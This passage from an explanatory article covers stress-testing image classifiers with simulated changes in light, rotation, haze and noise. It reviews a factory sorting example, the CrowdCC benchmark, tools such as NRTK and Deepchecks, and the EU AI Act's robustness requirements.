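| 1.2 | −6° | 96.9% (96.1–97.7) | 97.3% | Plate, 95.0% | Pass |
| 1.2 | 6° | 96.7% (95.9–97.5) | 97.1% | Plate, 94.6% | Pass |
| 0.8 | −6° | 96.3% (95.5–97.1) | 96.7% | Hinge, 93.8% | Pass |
| 0.8 | 6° | 96.1% (95.3–96.9) | 96.4% | Hinge, 93.2% | Pass |
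| 0.7 | −6° | 93.2% (92.1–94.3) | 93.4% | Hinge, 81.6% | Fail (both criteria) |
| 0.7 | 6° | 92.9% (91.8–94.0) | 93.0% | Hinge, 80.6% | Fail (both criteria) |

Pass criterion: lower end of the 95% interval at least 95% for all parts and at least 90% for each type.

With the camera straight, the classifier would have passed at a brightness factor of 0.7 if judged on overall accuracy alone. It fails there only because black hinges are hard to see in dim light. The combined sets show a second problem, which is that dimming and turning together lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Dimming to 0.7 lowers it by 2.6 points and a 6° turn by 1.3, but the two together lower it by 5.7.

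The report also contains a degradation plot for light. The horizontal axis runs from a factor of 0.5 to 1.2, and the vertical axis from 50% to 100% accuracy. One line shows all parts, with vertical bars for the confidence intervals, and another shows hinges. Dashed horizontal lines mark 95% and 90%, and grey shading marks the range from 0.7 to 1.2. The line for all parts is almost flat down to 0.8 and then bends downwards. The line for hinges drops much faster and crosses 90% between 0.8 and 0.7. Straight segments join the points so that readers don't infer measurements that nobody made. A second panel shows rotation on the same vertical scale.

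The written verdict fits in a few lines:

> The classifier does not pass over the full range of light, but it passes at every tested setting with a light factor from 0.8 to 1.2 and the camera turned by up to 6°. We recommend installing it with a monitor that stops the line when the light factor falls below 0.8, as it did in 29 of the 720 hours measured. At a factor of 0.7 with the camera straight, the classifier got 57 hinges wrong and took 49 of them for plates. We did not test the extra sensor noise of real dim light, shadows, a camera tilted towards the belt, motion blur, dirt on the lens or overlapping parts. The results apply to this network file, not to a retrained one. Before installation, we will photograph 300 real parts with the lamps dimmed to 0.8 and the camera turned by 6°.

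The original claim is still correct, but it would have given the factory no reason to buy a light monitor. In the dimmest hours, the hinge station would have lost more than a tenth of its parts, and almost a fifth if the camera had also turned.

The test with real parts is important because it checks whether the artificial darkening was realistic, and it takes an afternoon. It can be small because the sweep identifies the part of the range where a failure is most likely. NRTK's documentation recommends the same sequence of using simulated changes to decide which real data to collect. It also suggests describing such results as signs of possible sensitivity, not as proof that a system will fail in operation.

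If the factory retrains the network on darkened hinges, it should repeat the test on new photographs.

### What another team needs to repeat the test

A setting such as "light 0.7" is not enough to reproduce a result. The factory's report therefore has an appendix like this one:

| Item | Entry in the report |
|---|---|
| Network | 8-bit version, with a checksum of the file; one training run |
| Images | 2,000 photographs, one per part, none used in training or tuning; checksums attached |
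| Software | PyTorch 2.11.0 and the test script itself |
| Light | Pixel value × factor, on a scale from 0 to 1; 1 means no change |
| Rotation | Degrees about the image centre, positive anti-clockwise; bilinear interpolation |
| Order | Rotate, multiply, clip, crop to 896 × 896, resize to 224 × 224, normalise |
| Borders | The original is 1,280 × 1,024, so the crop contains no blank corners |
| File format | Altered images kept in memory, with no further compression |
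| Random seeds | None, since neither change is random |
| Training augmentations | Random crops and light factors from 0.9 to 1.1; no rotation or mirroring |
| Results | Every prediction, with image identifier, setting and label |

The training augmentations affect how to interpret the table. The network was trained on light factors from 0.9 to 1.1, so its good scores at those two settings are expected. It was never trained on rotated parts, which makes the small drops in score at 3° more reassuring. For a test that uses noise, the appendix would also need to give the seed, or the rule for deriving one from each image's identifier.

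Maheshwari's 2022 sweep shows what can go wrong without such an appendix. The noise parameter is labeled a standard deviation in the text and a variance in the tables, so readers have to work out which is meant from the accuracies. The paper names imgaug, the software library used to make the changes, but not its version. It does link to its code, which is the best safeguard against an ambiguous description.

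The *CrowdCC* benchmark is a better model. Hasan and Peng list all 23 of their corruptions in one table, with the physical cause, the name of each parameter and its value at three levels. Here is part of it:

| Corruption | Cause | Parameter | Light | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Sensor read noise | Standard deviation | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Low light | Underexposure and photon noise | Exposure ↓ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
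| | | Photons ↓ | 1,200 | 800 | 400 |
| | | Read noise | 0.0015 | 0.0030 | 0.0060 |
| Motion blur | Camera shake | Length ÷ head spacing | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Video compression | H.264 encoding | CRF (compression setting) | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Lost field of view † | Part of the scene cropped away | Share cropped | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

An arrow marks a parameter that falls as the corruption gets stronger. A dagger marks a corruption that changes the correct answer, as cropping does when it removes people from the picture. Seven of the 23 corruptions do this, and Hasan and Peng correct the labels for each. The "low light" rows also include noise, which the factory's test left out. A real sensor in dim light collects fewer photons, so its images become noisier as well as darker.

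A motion blur of five pixels hardly affects a face that fills the picture but can erase one in a distant crowd, so Hasan and Peng define blur length relative to the typical distance between neighbouring heads. They convert this into pixels in a second table, where the typical blur at the highest level is 4.3 pixels in one image collection and 8.7 in another.

They also explain where many of the values come from. For rain and snow, for example, they measured properties such as contrast and brightness in photographs of real bad weather, and kept the artificial images between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those measurements.

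The table still does not give the scale for the noise values, though 0 to 1 is the only plausible one. Some levels differ in more than one way. For example, the lost field of view moves from the right-hand side to a corner between the light and moderate levels. Hasan and Peng acknowledge that they did not test combined corruptions or naturally degraded images.

### What current tools do

Engineers can use NRTK to study questions such as whether a cheaper lens would be good enough, which they cannot do by brightening or rotating pictures with a general image library. NRTK can change the scene before the camera records it, imitate the sensor, or add compression afterwards. Some of its functions use pyBSM, a library that models how light travels through the atmosphere and how a camera turns it into pixels. The user can set physical quantities such as focal length, aperture, pixel size and turbulence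 strength. The horizontal axis of a degradation curve then has a physical unit, and an engineer can compare camera designs before buying one.

*How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, a 2026 tutorial by RichardWebster and Veenhuis, tests whether an object detector for drone images can cope with haze and with raindrops on the lens. It runs the detector on one aerial photograph and treats the 23 people and vehicles detected as the right answers. The score is mean average precision, which is 1 if the detector finds the same objects again and falls as it misses some or adds false ones.

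They start with a haze factor of 0, which should change nothing, and get a score of exactly 1. They then test 30 factors from 0 to 2.7. The score falls almost in a straight line and reaches zero at about 2.5, with small objects disappearing first. In their sample wording for a report, a factor of about 1.0 already erases small and background detections, and use above 1.5 would require a remedy. For raindrops, they test 15 settings from 0 to 275 drops. This curve is more jagged because the score depends on where the drops land as well as how many there are. They recommend repeating the test with several random seeds.

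The tutorial is a good template for the workflow, but its results come from a single photograph, as RichardWebster and Veenhuis acknowledge. It uses the detector's own output as the ground truth, so the score measures consistency rather than accuracy. The haze factor is not a distance, so a pilot cannot tell whether 1.5 means visibility of 200 metres or two kilometres.

The code also differs from the text. The text attributes part of the result to a depth map that makes the haze thickest at the horizon, but the printed code never passes a depth map to the haze function, which then treats the scene as flat. Anyone repeating the test from the description alone would run a different one.

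Other tools can apply a pass mark automatically. Deepchecks' *Robustness Report*, part of a library for checking machine learning models, alters a set of images, measures the change in performance and shows the classes most affected. In its example with handwritten digits, random changes of brightness and contrast lower precision by 0.03%, while random shifts, scaling and rotation lower it by 19.8%. One more line of code makes the check fail if any loss exceeds 5%, so a company could run it on every new version of a classifier.

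A check like this can warn of a problem but cannot replace a sweep. It draws a random amount of change for each image, so it cannot locate the point at which a classifier starts to fail. Its default changes for colour images affect only colour and brightness, so it would not have tested the factory's classifier on rotated parts. A tester who relies on it should add the changes that matter for the application.

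### What official rules ask for

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal requirements relevant to stress tests. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many uses in employment, education and law enforcement, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. A machine that sorts brackets would probably not count as high-risk.

*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its environment. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum accuracy and does not mention altered images.

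Other articles are hard to satisfy with a single accuracy figure. *Article 13* requires the instructions to also cover robustness and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy. Where appropriate, they must describe performance for particular groups of people. If the factory's classifier were a high-risk system, its provider would have to mention the loss of accuracy in dim light. *Article 9* requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which is close to fixing pass criteria before the run. The European Commission's text of Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.

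None of these duties applies yet. The first group was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

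Guidance from regulators is more concrete, though not binding. In its guide on robustness, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, gives the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a car and must still do so when the picture is rotated by 5°. AESIA notes that such a check guarantees nothing about other images, and recommends making the checks as extensive as possible. Testers can do this with an augmented validation set, by rotating every image by the same 5° and counting the failures. AESIA's companion guide on accuracy discusses statistical significance and quotes the Act's requirement to document accuracy for specific groups as well as overall.

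Technical standards may eventually specify the details. ISO's draft international standard 24029-3 has sections on measuring robustness by drops in performance and on testing the response to a particular perturbation. A European standard on accuracy is at an earlier stage. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page of DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the project's start date. Even finished standards are unlikely to contain universal pass marks. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that tests, metrics and thresholds all have to fit the conditions in which a system operates, and that small changes in those conditions can call for a very different evaluation.
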